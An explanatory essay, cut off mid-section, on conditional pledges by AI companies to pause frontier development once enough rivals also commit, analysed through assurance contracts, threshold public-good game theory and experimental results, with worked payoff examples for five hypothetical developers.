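# Pledges to Pause AI Development Only if Enough Rivals Also Pause

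## What a minimum-participation pledge is

A minimum-participation pledge is a promise by an AI company to pause work on more capable models once enough of its rivals have also bound themselves to pause. Until then, the company has no obligation to pause. These companies are frontier developers, which can train models at or near the most capable level of the day. A pause is a temporary stop to specified work, and slowing the work without stopping it is called pacing. Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August 2026 there was still no formal agreement to pause or pace development.

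Developers attach a condition because a developer that pauses alone gives up models it would have trained and sold, for little benefit, while its rivals go on training theirs. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, says that a single lab could stop immediately, but that the main effect would be to change which company is in front. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everybody stopped. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment never to train a system without adequate safeguards guaranteed in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead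 "wouldn't actually help anyone", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*.

This argument may be correct, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. A conditional pledge is a fairly easy way to find out which companies mean it, since a company whose only objection is that its rivals would carry on gives up very little by signing.

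One sentence in Anthropic's essay comes close to such a pledge. If systems existed for checking that developers elsewhere had really stopped, Anthropic writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that rivals "at or near the frontier" did the same and outsiders could check it. Anthropic is stating an expectation rather than making a promise, but the sentence contains most of the issues a drafter has to settle, starting with who the other developers are.

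In December 2026, a list of the companies near the frontier could have three names or more than twenty. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models in the United States. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's aggregate measure of model capability, are consistent with that description. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of the index in October and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was the closest Google had come since February. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In China, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive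 models, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on average, and Mantell and Stewart put the gap on cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. A pledge has to specify whether four months behind counts as "near" the frontier. Nolan presumed that Anthropic had OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in mind, all of them American, although the essay calls for labs in multiple countries.

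### The assurance contract

Minimum-participation pledges are based on the assurance contract, a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others make the same promise. The idea is familiar from crowdfunding. Suppose a neighbourhood wants a playground that costs £10,000, and a website asks residents to put in £50 each. If 200 people contribute by the end of the month, building starts. If only 199 do, they all get a full refund.

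The philosopher David Schmidtz set out the idea in *The Limits of Government* (1991), a book about whether people need a state to force them to pay for things that benefit everyone. In a review, Klosko (1992) called the assurance contract Schmidtz's main innovation on that problem and described it as "in essence a money-back guarantee". Schmidtz's version required everybody to contribute, and nobody could enforce it against one party unless all the others had cooperated. Economists had already been studying the same structure as a fundraising rule with a "provision point", the total that must come in before a project goes ahead. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, credits Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) and Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) with showing that such a rule can get even purely self-interested people to contribute.

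Tabarrok explains why with the example of a flood. A town needs a six-foot dike to hold back a rising river. If the dike is any lower, the water will come over it and the digging will have been wasted. Flood protection is a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they helped to produce it. In this example it is a threshold public good, because contributions below a minimum produce no benefit.

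A resident might stay at home for two different reasons. They may fear that too few others will turn up and their effort will be wasted, or they may hope to free ride, getting the benefit without helping because enough others turn up. To separate the two, Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbours. The town may still flood, because each resident would gladly dig with the others but sees no point in digging alone.

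Suppose the mayor now announces that work will begin only if enough people gather at the town hall to finish the dike. This removes the fear of wasted effort, which is all the crowdfunding site does for its backers, but free riders still have the same reason not to help. So the mayor instead requires every resident to agree to help before work begins. Each resident is now pivotal, meaning that the project happens with that person's agreement and fails without it, so no one can free ride. Everyone agreeing is then an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice.

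Everyone staying at home is also an equilibrium. A resident who expects the neighbours to refuse has no reason to walk to the town hall, and if all the residents expect this, nobody goes and they all turn out to be right. Tabarrok considers the good outcome weak for this reason, and also because one resident's mistake is enough to flood the town. He proposes that an organiser pay everyone who accepted if the contract fails, so that under the unanimous rule accepting is the better choice whatever the others do. Someone has to provide that money, or at least be ready to.

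Klosko had a different worry, that unanimity gives great leverage to anyone who refuses. As Schmidtz accepted, some people honestly do not want the project at the price, but someone who does want it can pretend not to. A holdout is a party that, for either reason, withholds agreement the others need.

In the AI case, the public good is time for safety research and for governments to catch up with the technology. Everyone gets that time, including a developer that never signed and keeps working. The public statement that no lab can risk stopping alone is consistent with both of the resident's reasons for staying at home, since a company would say it whether it feared wasting its sacrifice or intended to keep training while the others paused.

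The comparison with the dike also fails in ways that matter for drafting. A resident who doesn't help does not lower the dike, but an outsider in AI can undo the effect of the others' pause, because it may build the system they stopped building. Anthropic points out that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A company that stops too early also can't get back three months of lost work the way a backer can get back £50 from a website. The number of participants must therefore be settled before anyone stops.

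### Four kinds of promise

Take six developers, A to F. Company A could promise to pause in any of these forms:

1. Unconditional: "We will pause on 1 March."
2. Conditional on one rival: "We will pause once B has bound itself to pause."
3. Conditional on a number: "We will pause once at least four of the six developers, ourselves included, have bound themselves to pause."
4. Conditional on named rivals: "We will pause once B and C have both bound themselves to pause."

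The wording "has bound itself" matters because a pledge that depends on what rivals do can end in deadlock. Anthropic's sentence depends on other developers actually slowing or pausing. If two companies each sincerely publish that sentence, each can wait forever for the other to stop first without breaking its word. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock because its condition is the other party's signature, so all the promises fall due at the same time.

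No rival can block an unconditional promise to pause, but such a promise has all the weaknesses of stopping alone. A promise tied to one rival would suit a race between two companies, but Google is not far behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's score of 166 in October was eight points below Anthropic's November record. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points between open and closed models, which it equated with four months. By that rough measure, a pause by Anthropic and OpenAI alone would give the world about four months before a third company caught up.

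The third form is the simplest version of the minimum-participation pledge. It is usually written "m of n", where n is the total number of developers and m, the threshold, is the smallest number of participants that triggers the pause. With four of six, fifteen different groups of exactly four could trigger it, and ten of those include A. It takes three refusals to prevent the pause, so no single company has a veto. The drawback for A is that the threshold doesn't depend on which developers participate, so A might pause alongside the three weakest while the strongest continues. A drafter should also write "ourselves included" or "ourselves excluded", because otherwise "four developers" could mean A and three rivals or A and four rivals.

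Naming the rivals that must pause ensures that a company doesn't pause alongside the wrong ones, and it gives each named company a veto. A pledge could use the list of six companies that signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House in September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitment covers audits and internal controls and contains no promise to pause. It remains voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which gives the same list in December but with SpaceX in place of xAI. That substitution, after barely two months, shows that even a list of six names needs a clause covering successors and owners. The list also includes no Chinese companies.

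A pledge can combine these forms. For example, its condition could be "four of the six, including B and C", which is probably closer to what a leading developer would accept than either requirement alone.

### The parts of a pledge

The condition on other developers' participation is the trigger, whichever form it takes. A company is a signatory from the day it makes the promise, even if the pause never happens. A usable pledge has six parts, and the right-hand column shows how fully Anthropic's June sentence covers each one.

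| Part | What the drafter has to decide | In Anthropic's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Act promised | Which work stops, for instance training runs above a stated size, or new releases | "Slow down or temporarily pause", with neither defined |
| Threshold number | How many developers it takes to start the pause | No figure |
| Trigger set | Which developers count towards that number | Others "at or near the frontier" |
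| Certifier | Who declares that enough developers have signed, and who checks that they have stopped | Verification required, but no body named |
| Start date | How soon after the declaration the work stops | None |
| Release condition | What ends the pause, or frees one signatory from it | "Temporarily", with no end point |

Anthropic accepts in the same essay that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The adjudicator has to count signatures, which is clerical work, and confirm that companies have stopped training. The second task is much harder because, as Anthropic notes, training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos.

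In an invented example with all six parts, Company A pledges to start no training run above a stated amount of computing power once four of the six listed developers, including A, have signed the same pledge and an agreed auditor has certified the signatures. The pause begins thirty days after certification and lasts six months, or until the auditor finds that fewer than four are still complying. Small changes to these terms would alter the pledge considerably. If all six developers had to take part, any one of them could block the pause. Without the auditor, A would have only its rivals' word that enough companies had signed. Without the clause that ends the pause early, A would have to stay paused for the full six months even if the others had resumed training.

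## How the trigger changes the decision to sign

In a simple example, five equally capable developers (n = 5) each decide whether to pause. A developer that pauses loses sales and falls behind its rivals, for a total loss of c = 10. Its pause also gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of b = 4 from the extra time for safety research. These numbers are invented, and the results depend only on the ratio of c to b.

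A developer that pauses alone gets 4 − 10 = −6. Whatever the others do, its own pause gains it 4 and loses it 10, so it is always 6 better off if it keeps training. Yet if all five pause, each gets 5 × 4 − 10 = 10, compared with 0 if none do.

| Developers pausing | Each pausing developer gets | Each other developer gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 10 |
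| 2 | −2 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

### The smallest pause worth joining

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) studied choices of this kind, where each person picks one of two options and everyone's result depends on how many pick each. His opening example is ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, although one of them said that they would all wear helmets, and nobody would mind, if the league made them. Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma from two people to many and identified a crucial number, k. This is the size of the smallest group whose members would be better off if they all restrained themselves than if nobody did, even if everyone outside the group carried on as before.

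When k developers pause, each of them gains kb − c. The minimum viable coalition is the smallest whole number k for which this gain is positive. Here b = 4 and c = 10, so the minimum is three developers. If only two pause, each loses 2, and if three pause, each gains 2.

Once three have paused, the remaining two have no reason to follow. Each gets 12 as an outsider but would get only 10 if both joined, because each would lose 10 by pausing and gain only 8 from the two extra pauses. Schelling also noticed that a restrained group can be too large, leaving the others too comfortable to form a group of their own. In the five-developer model, even the smallest viable group has this effect.

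The model assumes that outsiders do the pausing developers no harm beyond failing to help. Schelling contrasts ship owners who want a lighthouse with whalers who limit their catch. The ship owners only need enough members to share the cost, however many other ships use the light. The whalers won't benefit from their restraint, however many of them there are, if enough other boats hunt without limit. AI development is probably closer to whaling. Suppose that every developer that keeps training costs each pausing developer 1 in lost customers. A pausing group of three would then only break even, at 12 − 10 − 2 = 0 each, so the minimum viable coalition would rise to four. The calculations below leave this effect out, so they somewhat overstate the benefits of small pauses.

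Knowing k is not enough to form a coalition, because each of the three developers still gains 6 by resuming training while the other two pause. Schelling thought that such situations need coercion, an enforceable contract, central control of the choice, or "some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's". A minimum-participation pledge is an example of the last.

### Adding the trigger

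Suppose each developer can now sign a pledge to pause if at least m of the five, itself included, have signed. They all decide at the same time, and signatories keep their word. If fewer than m sign, everyone goes on training and gets nothing. The effect of one developer's signature depends on what the other four do:

- If fewer than m − 1 of them sign, there is no pause either way, and signing makes no difference.
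- If exactly m − 1 of them sign, the developer is pivotal. It gets mb − c by signing and nothing by refusing.
- If m or more of them sign, the pause happens anyway. Signing adds b to the developer's own benefit and costs it c, so it loses c − b = 6.

A developer that pauses without a trigger always loses 6, but with a trigger it loses 6 only if the pause would have happened without its signature. When its signature triggers the pause, the developer gains 2 with a threshold of m = 3, 6 with m = 4 and 10 with m = 5. A threshold below the minimum viable coalition is useless, because with m = 2 the developer whose signature triggered the pause would lose 2.

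When m is 3 or more, it is an equilibrium for exactly m developers to sign. A signatory that withdrew would end the pause and lose mb − c, and an outsider that joined would lose 6. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign, just as it was for the residents in the flood example to stay at home, because a single signature would not trigger the pause.

The good equilibrium can also take several forms. With m = 3, any of ten groups of three could sign, and each developer would prefer to be outside the group that does, because outsiders get 12 and signatories get 2. With m = 4, there are five possible groups, and the outsider gets 16 while each signatory gets 6. This conflict over who signs disappears only with m = 5, because all five developers have to sign and each gets 10.

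### How likely a pause is

When the developers are identical, the model does not determine which three will sign. One way to get a prediction is to look for a mixed equilibrium, in which every developer signs with the same probability p, set so that signing and refusing are equally attractive. Hong and Karp (2012) solved a game of this form for climate treaties in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*. Dividing every payoff in the five-developer model by four gives their game with a cost of 2.5, where the smallest worthwhile agreement has three members.

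Hong and Karp cite an older result in game theory that lets p represent rivals' uncertainty about a developer's decision, rather than a developer choosing at random. Each developer knows what it will do, but its costs differ slightly from its rivals' in ways they can't observe, so they can only assign a probability to its decision. That seems a fair description of how AI companies see each other.

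For m = 3, a developer gains 2 by signing if exactly two of the other four sign, and loses 6 if three or four of them do. The expected gain and the expected loss have to be equal:

2 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 6 × [4p³(1 − p) + p⁴]

Here 6p²(1 − p)² is the probability that exactly two of four sign, and the square bracket is the probability that three or four do. Dividing both sides by 6p² gives

2(1 − p)² = 4p(1 − p) + p²

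which rearranges to 5p² − 8p + 2 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is p = (8 − √24) / 10, or about 0.31. The pause happens if at least three of the five sign, and the probability of that is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵, about 18%.

When m = 4, a developer gains 6 by signing if exactly three others sign and loses 6 by signing if all four others do. It is indifferent between signing and not signing when 4p³(1 − p) = p⁴, which gives p = 0.8 and a pause about 74% of the time.

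With m = 5, signing is never worse for a developer than refusing, because at most four others can sign and the pause can't happen without the fifth. If every developer follows that logic, all five sign.

| Threshold number | Gain from signing when pivotal | Probability that each signs | Probability of a pause | Average result for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.31 | 18% | 1.1 |
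| 4 | 6 | 0.80 | 74% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

In the table, requiring more signatures makes a pause more likely. A higher threshold raises the gain from a pivotal signature, because more developers pause alongside the signatory, and it makes it less likely that enough others will sign anyway. With m = 3, each developer can reasonably hope that three of the other four will sign and trigger the pause. The table assumes that all five would like a full pause to happen, and the figures change completely if even one would refuse on any terms.

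In Hong and Karp's model, treaty members don't fix a threshold in advance. They join first, then do whatever is best for the members as a group. Three members would pause in such a game because each gains 2, so the threshold is three even though nobody set it. A written threshold of four is meant to keep three developers from pausing without the fourth. But if only three sign, they would still gain by making a second agreement to pause anyway, and if the fourth developer expects them to, it has little reason to sign the first agreement. The higher threshold helps only if rivals believe that three signatories would keep training.

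The order in which companies decide also matters. Battaglini and Palfrey observe that international agreements usually begin with a small group of countries and may take years to collect enough ratifications. Suppose the five developers decide publicly, one after another, with m = 3, and cannot change their minds. The first can refuse because four remain and only three are needed. The second can also refuse because three still remain. Each of the last three is then pivotal, so they all sign. The pause is certain, but the two companies that refused get 12 each, while the three that signed get 2 each. A company that expected this would try to be the first to announce that it will never sign.

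### What refunds fix

The economists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal worked out much of the underlying theory in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). They analysed a group in which each member chooses whether to make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the public good only if enough members contribute. They compared a rule that refunds the contributions after a failure with a rule that doesn't. Under both rules, it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number to contribute. The refund makes a difference when nobody is sure what the others will do. For every mixed equilibrium without a refund, they found a corresponding one with a refund in which more people contribute on average.

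The example of the five developers shows how large that difference can be. Suppose each developer has to stop work on the day it signs and can't recover the cost of 10. The pause is worth 12 to each of them if at least three stop, and nothing otherwise. A developer would then need to be at least 83% sure that exactly two others would sign. If the other four decide independently, each with the same probability of signing, the chance that exactly two sign is never higher than 37.5%. So no developer signs unless it can predict its rivals better than that. A pledge that binds only when the trigger is met works like a refund, so a developer doesn't need such confidence to sign.

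The refund doesn't get rid of the bad outcomes, though. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium in which people make definite choices remains one when a refund is added, and that the refund can create others, including some in which the effort fails. If m = 5, two developers could sign and three refuse, and none would gain by switching because the pledge still wouldn't take effect. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million equilibria when 25 people face a unanimous rule, and the public good gets built in just one of them.

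Many of those failures are fragile, as Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman showed in *Provision of Public Goods* (1989). They let people choose how much to give instead of only whether to give. Their example is a streetlight. Suppose it costs 1, two neighbours each value it at 0.6, and a collector returns the money if the total falls short. Both giving nothing is an equilibrium, since neither wants to pay the whole cost alone. But no sensible neighbour would offer more than 0.6. If each knows that the other will give less than 0.6, each also knows that the light needs more than 0.4 from them. Offering less than that can't help, and offering slightly more costs nothing unless the light gets built. Once both have reasoned this way, the only stable outcomes left are those in which they build the light.

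AI developers could do the equivalent by each offering a length of pause, or a cut in computing power, that would take effect once the offers add up to a set amount. Bagnoli and Lipman's result then requires everyone to know what a pause is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption. They think a little uncertainty would do little damage in the streetlight case, but the uncertainty among AI companies is probably not small.

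Bagnoli and Lipman also found that the result no longer holds when the public good comes in several sizes. Suppose the two neighbours could have a second streetlight. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. The first costs 1, and the pair costs 2.3. The second light is worth buying, because it adds 1.3 to the cost and is worth 1.4 to the two neighbours together. But if they buy both, at least one neighbour must pay 1 or more, and that neighbour could save 1 by giving up only the second light, which they value at 0.7. Similarly, a pause among three of five developers delivers part of the benefit, which is enough to weaken the case for a pause among all five. Their remedy is to collect money for one light at a time and stop permanently at the first round that falls short.

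According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements without cost will bargain their way to an efficient result. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (1997) object, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, that people first decide separately whether to take part in a voluntary agreement, and only those who take part then bargain. Someone who expects the others to reach a deal may prefer to stay out. In their model, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs are enough to prevent the efficient one.

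A pledge that requires all five developers is less likely to work if signing brings a loss whether or not the pause happens. Suppose legal fees and awkward conversations with investors make that loss 1, a tenth of what each developer gains from a full pause. A developer will then sign only if it sees more than a 10% chance that all four of its rivals will. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each has to be more than 56% likely to do so. The pause can still happen, but only if developers are optimistic enough about their rivals signing. Dixit and Olson's way of restoring efficiency involves a form of coercion, which for AI developers would presumably have to come from governments.

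### Paying signatories when the pledge fails

In Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who accepted if the contract fails. With a bonus of 1 added to the m = 5 pledge, a developer that signs gets 10 if the other four also sign and 1 if any of them refuses. A developer that refuses gets nothing either way. Signing is now strictly better whatever the others do, so a pessimistic developer has the same reason to sign as an optimistic one. If all five sign, the organiser pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a bank run and so never has to pay out.

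When the trigger is below unanimity, the bonus is less powerful. With m = 3, a developer that expects three others to sign still prefers to stay out and collect 12. But the bonus does remove every equilibrium in which the pledge fails. If too few have signed, any outsider gains by joining, because it either collects the bonus or completes the group. In the definite equilibria that remain, exactly three developers sign.

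It also makes a pause more likely when the developers can't coordinate. In the calculation for m = 3, a bonus of 1 raises each developer's probability of signing from 0.31 to 0.41, and the probability of a pause from 18% to 34%. The organiser would expect to pay out a little under 1 in total, and the five developers together would be better off by about 6.5. With m = 4, the same bonus raises the probability of a pause only from 74% to 76%, because most developers would sign anyway.

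Tabarrok's guarantee of success, like Bagnoli and Lipman's, assumes that everyone's value for the public good is known. Tabarrok also worked through a case in which each person's value is private and could be anything from zero to a maximum. In that case, an organiser who sets the terms to maximise profit succeeds only half the time. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that this kind of uncertainty is the main reason such contracts won't raise much money in practice, since it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

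Suppose a pledge requires all five developers to sign and pays those who signed a bonus if it fails. If one developer would refuse any pause, the pledge is certain to fail, and the other four can safely sign for the money even if they have no intention of pausing. A signature is then weaker evidence that a company means to pause. Good publicity may already have this effect, because a company that signs a pledge it expects to fail gets credit for signing without having to pause.

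### What people do in experiments

Theory doesn't settle whether people hold back mainly because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free ride. Robyn Dawes, John Orbell, Randy Simmons and Alphons van de Kragt tested this in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986). They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 to keep or contribute. If enough members contributed, everyone received $10, so those who had kept their $5 ended up with $15. If too few did, those who had contributed ended up with nothing. A second version removed the fear of wasted effort by refunding contributions when the group failed. A third removed the temptation to free ride by making those who had kept their $5 hand it over if the group succeeded.

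About half of the participants contributed under the ordinary rules. Adding a refund raised that to roughly three in five, and making free riding impossible raised it to more than four in five. Every minimum-participation pledge removes the fear of pausing alone, but on this evidence that fear is a smaller obstacle than the temptation to free ride. Only a high threshold does much to reduce that temptation.

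Other experimenters have found that refunds matter more when people play repeatedly. For *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) ran 45 sessions of ten Canadian students each. Students received 10 tokens per round and decided privately how many to contribute. If the group reached a threshold, every member got a reward, whether or not they had contributed. Most sessions lasted 25 rounds. The groups differed in whether members could give any amount or only all 10 tokens or none, and in whether they got their tokens back if the group missed the threshold.

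The all-or-nothing game with a threshold of 50 tokens is the closest match to a pledge. Five of the ten players must contribute to reach that threshold. The table shows the number of rounds in which groups reached it, for rewards between 11 and 30 tokens.

| | Tokens lost after a failure | Tokens refunded after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 9 of 139 rounds (6%) | 22 of 75 rounds (29%) |
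| Any amount | 34 of 189 rounds (18%) | 31 of 75 rounds (41%) |

In the all-or-nothing game, groups succeeded more than four times as often with the refund, although they still failed in most rounds. Letting people choose how much to contribute also helped. Cadsby and Maynes think this is because it gives the group an obvious fair share to aim for, 5 tokens each, which the all-or-nothing rule doesn't offer.

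Two of the sessions suggest why repetition makes refunds more valuable. In both, players could give any amount, the threshold was 50, and the reward was only 7.5 tokens. Without a refund, contributions averaged 39 tokens over the first five rounds and 0.3 over the last five. With a refund, they averaged 45.5 and 49.2. Cadsby and Maynes argue that some players always try to get away with giving less, and that a refund keeps the others from giving up in response. The refund didn't stop players from trying to give less, and the group that had it reached the threshold in only 7 of 25 rounds, often missing by a token or two.

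Raising the threshold reduced contributions when players would lose their tokens if the group fell short, but had no clear effect when they would get them back. This is encouraging for a pledge with a demanding trigger, though players in these games could choose how much to give. A couple of holdouts could still make a group succeed much less often. In one session with no refund and a reward of 30, one student never contributed and another gave almost nothing, and the group succeeded once in 25 rounds. Another group with the same rules succeeded 11 times.

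These sessions also allow a rough check on the mixed equilibrium. The calculation that gave 0.31 for the five developers, applied to the all-or-nothing games with a refund, predicts that players will contribute 9% of the time when the reward is 11 tokens, 39% when it is 20 and 50% when it is 30. The actual rates were 33%, 40% and 45%. The evidence is weak because there was only one session at each reward, but people seem to respond less to the size of the reward than the theory predicts, and to contribute much more than predicted when the gain is small. The figure of 18% for m = 3 may therefore be too low. However, a company with a legal department and a board might calculate its own interest more carefully than a student with ten tokens.

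A more recent experiment found much less benefit from refunds. *No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) reports that average contributions were only weakly higher with automatic refunds than with none. The game combined a threshold with a benefit that grew with each contribution, so perhaps a contribution to a failed effort felt less wasted. Refunds that people could choose to take afterwards did relatively poorly. This suggests that a pledge should lapse automatically when the trigger is missed, rather than leaving each signatory to decide whether to withdraw.

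Bonuses have worked well so far. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) added a bonus to the ordinary assurance contract, paid to people who contributed early to a campaign that then failed. They expected early contributions to encourage people who were willing to give if they saw others giving. They report that these bonuses nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost, and that the scheme paid for itself even after the payouts on failed campaigns.

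Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the developers' position. Several owners had to decide whether to sell an asset to a buyer who needed a minimum number of them to agree, and those who refused could earn more if the sale went ahead. By the second half of the sessions, owners who had been promised a bonus if the sale failed were selling 35% more often than those without one, and their groups met the threshold nearly twice as often. The five-developer model gives a similar improvement for m = 3, from 18% to 34%, though the match is partly luck because the model's bonus size is arbitrary.

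Tabarrok, who invented the mechanism and co-authored the crowdfunding experiment, says in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in the laboratory. Results from researchers with less of a stake in the idea would be welcome. The sums are also hard to compare, because a few dollars can sway a student, while a bonus for a frontier developer might have to cover a good part of what the company spends on preparing to stop.

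## Setting the number of developers required

If a pledge among five developers takes effect only when all five sign, none of them can keep developing while the others pause, but any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing. If only three must sign, the pause can go ahead without the other two, so each developer has a reason to refuse and let the others pause.

Suppose each developer in the five-developer model signs with probability 0.9, independently of the others and regardless of the threshold. The total gain is 50 if all five pause, 40 if four do and 30 if three do. Under these assumptions, a low threshold appears much better than a high one.

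| Threshold number | Refusals that stop the pause | Probability of a pause | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 59% | 29.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | 42.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 99% | 44.8 |

This argument wrongly assumes that developers are equally likely to sign whatever the threshold. In the earlier mixed equilibria, the probability of signing fell from 1 with a threshold of m = 5 to 0.80 with m = 4 and 0.31 with m = 3. If each developer would sign with probability 0.9 at a threshold of five, lowering the threshold to four isn't worthwhile if that probability falls below about 0.77. For a threshold of three, the break-even probability is about 0.67.

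### Refusers and free riders together

A drafter has to consider both problems at once. Suppose each developer is either willing, meaning that it would sign if its signature decided whether the pause happened, or opposed to a pause on any terms. No developer knows which of its rivals are willing. With m = 5, all the willing developers sign. With a lower m, some of them hold back if they expect enough others to sign, so the probability that any given developer signs never rises above 0.80 with m = 4 or 0.31 with m = 3. The table gives the expected total gain.

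| Probability that each developer is willing | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 22.8 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Requiring all five is best only if each developer is more than about 92% likely to be willing. Below that, requiring four is best until the probability drops to about 46%, when three becomes best. So a fairly small doubt about each rival justifies allowing for one refusal, but allowing for two requires a great deal of doubt.

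The table treats the developers' attitudes as independent, but they probably aren't. If the same government or investors influence all five developers, they are more likely to be all willing or all opposed, and a unanimous pledge does better than the table suggests.

The threshold is easier to choose when the drafter knows which developers will refuse. If one of the five developers is certain to stay out, a threshold of four means the pause needs all of the other four, so none of them can free ride. The ideal threshold is therefore the number of willing developers. But that number is hard to know, because a developer hoping to free ride will claim to be opposed.

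### When the parties choose the number themselves

Economists who study treaties have asked what minimum number of members the parties would pick if they had to agree on it first. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this in three stages. Countries set the minimum by unanimous vote, then each decides whether to sign, and finally they choose their actions, such as how far to cut pollution. Each country follows its own interest throughout. In equilibrium, the countries agree on a minimum and only some of them join.

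That outcome doesn't arise in the five-developer model. A developer voting on m, with no idea whether it will end up inside or outside the pause, has an m/5 chance of being a signatory. Its expected result is

(m/5)(4m − 10) + (1 − m/5)(4m) = 2m

which is 6, 8 or 10 for a threshold of three, four or five. Everyone would vote for five. More generally, McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, showed that identical parties who care only about their own payoffs will vote for whatever size gives the largest total gain.

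The threshold with the best average result is sometimes smaller than the whole group. Suppose the fifth developer is so far behind that its pause is worth only 1 to each company instead of 4. Its pause adds 5 to the total benefit and 10 to the total cost, so the five would do better on average with a threshold of four.

Unequal losses from pausing can have the same effect. Suppose the leading developer would lose 22 by pausing while the others would lose 10 each. In a pause of all five, the leader gets 20 − 22 = −2, so it refuses. In a pause of the other four, the leader gets 16 as an outsider and the others get 6 each. All five prefer this to no pause, so all five would vote for a threshold of four, even though the leader doesn't intend to sign. Carraro and colleagues' model gives a similar explanation for why countries support a minimum number of members for treaties they don't plan to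 join.

*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, by Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, extended the analysis to agreements among unequal countries, where any country can join. In a survey of climate negotiators, *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships. Smaller AI developers might also favour a large minimum, to avoid pausing while the leading developers continue.

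### What happens when groups lower the threshold

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) tested whether a lower threshold helps in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*. They put 196 students in Hamburg into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, students received 20 points and could join an agreement that made its members contribute all 20. Each full contribution gave every player in the group 8 points, so the ratio of cost to benefit was 2.5, as in the five-developer model. In some groups, the agreement took effect only if all four members joined, while in others it needed three. A third set of groups tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a threshold of three.

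| Rule | All four joined | Three joined | Agreement formed | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | – | 57% | 13.6 |
| At least three must join | 9% | 35% | 44% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 35% | 18% | 53% | 12.4 |

Lowering the threshold made no statistically significant difference to how often agreements formed, but contributions were clearly lower when three members were enough.

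If the players decided independently, a rough calculation from the 57% success rate under the unanimous rule implies that each joined about 87% of the time. At that rate, groups that needed only three members would have succeeded 91% of the time. They succeeded 44% of the time, which implies that each player joined about 58% of the time. This drop in willingness is about twice what would cancel the benefit of lowering the requirement from five developers to four in the developer model.

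In the mixed equilibrium, players join 50% of the time when the threshold is three and always when it is four. The students also joined more often at the higher threshold, but they free rode slightly less than predicted and failed much more often when unanimity was required.

### Why people reject profitable agreements

Free riding is part of the explanation, but people also turn down agreements that would leave them better off, because someone else would gain more.

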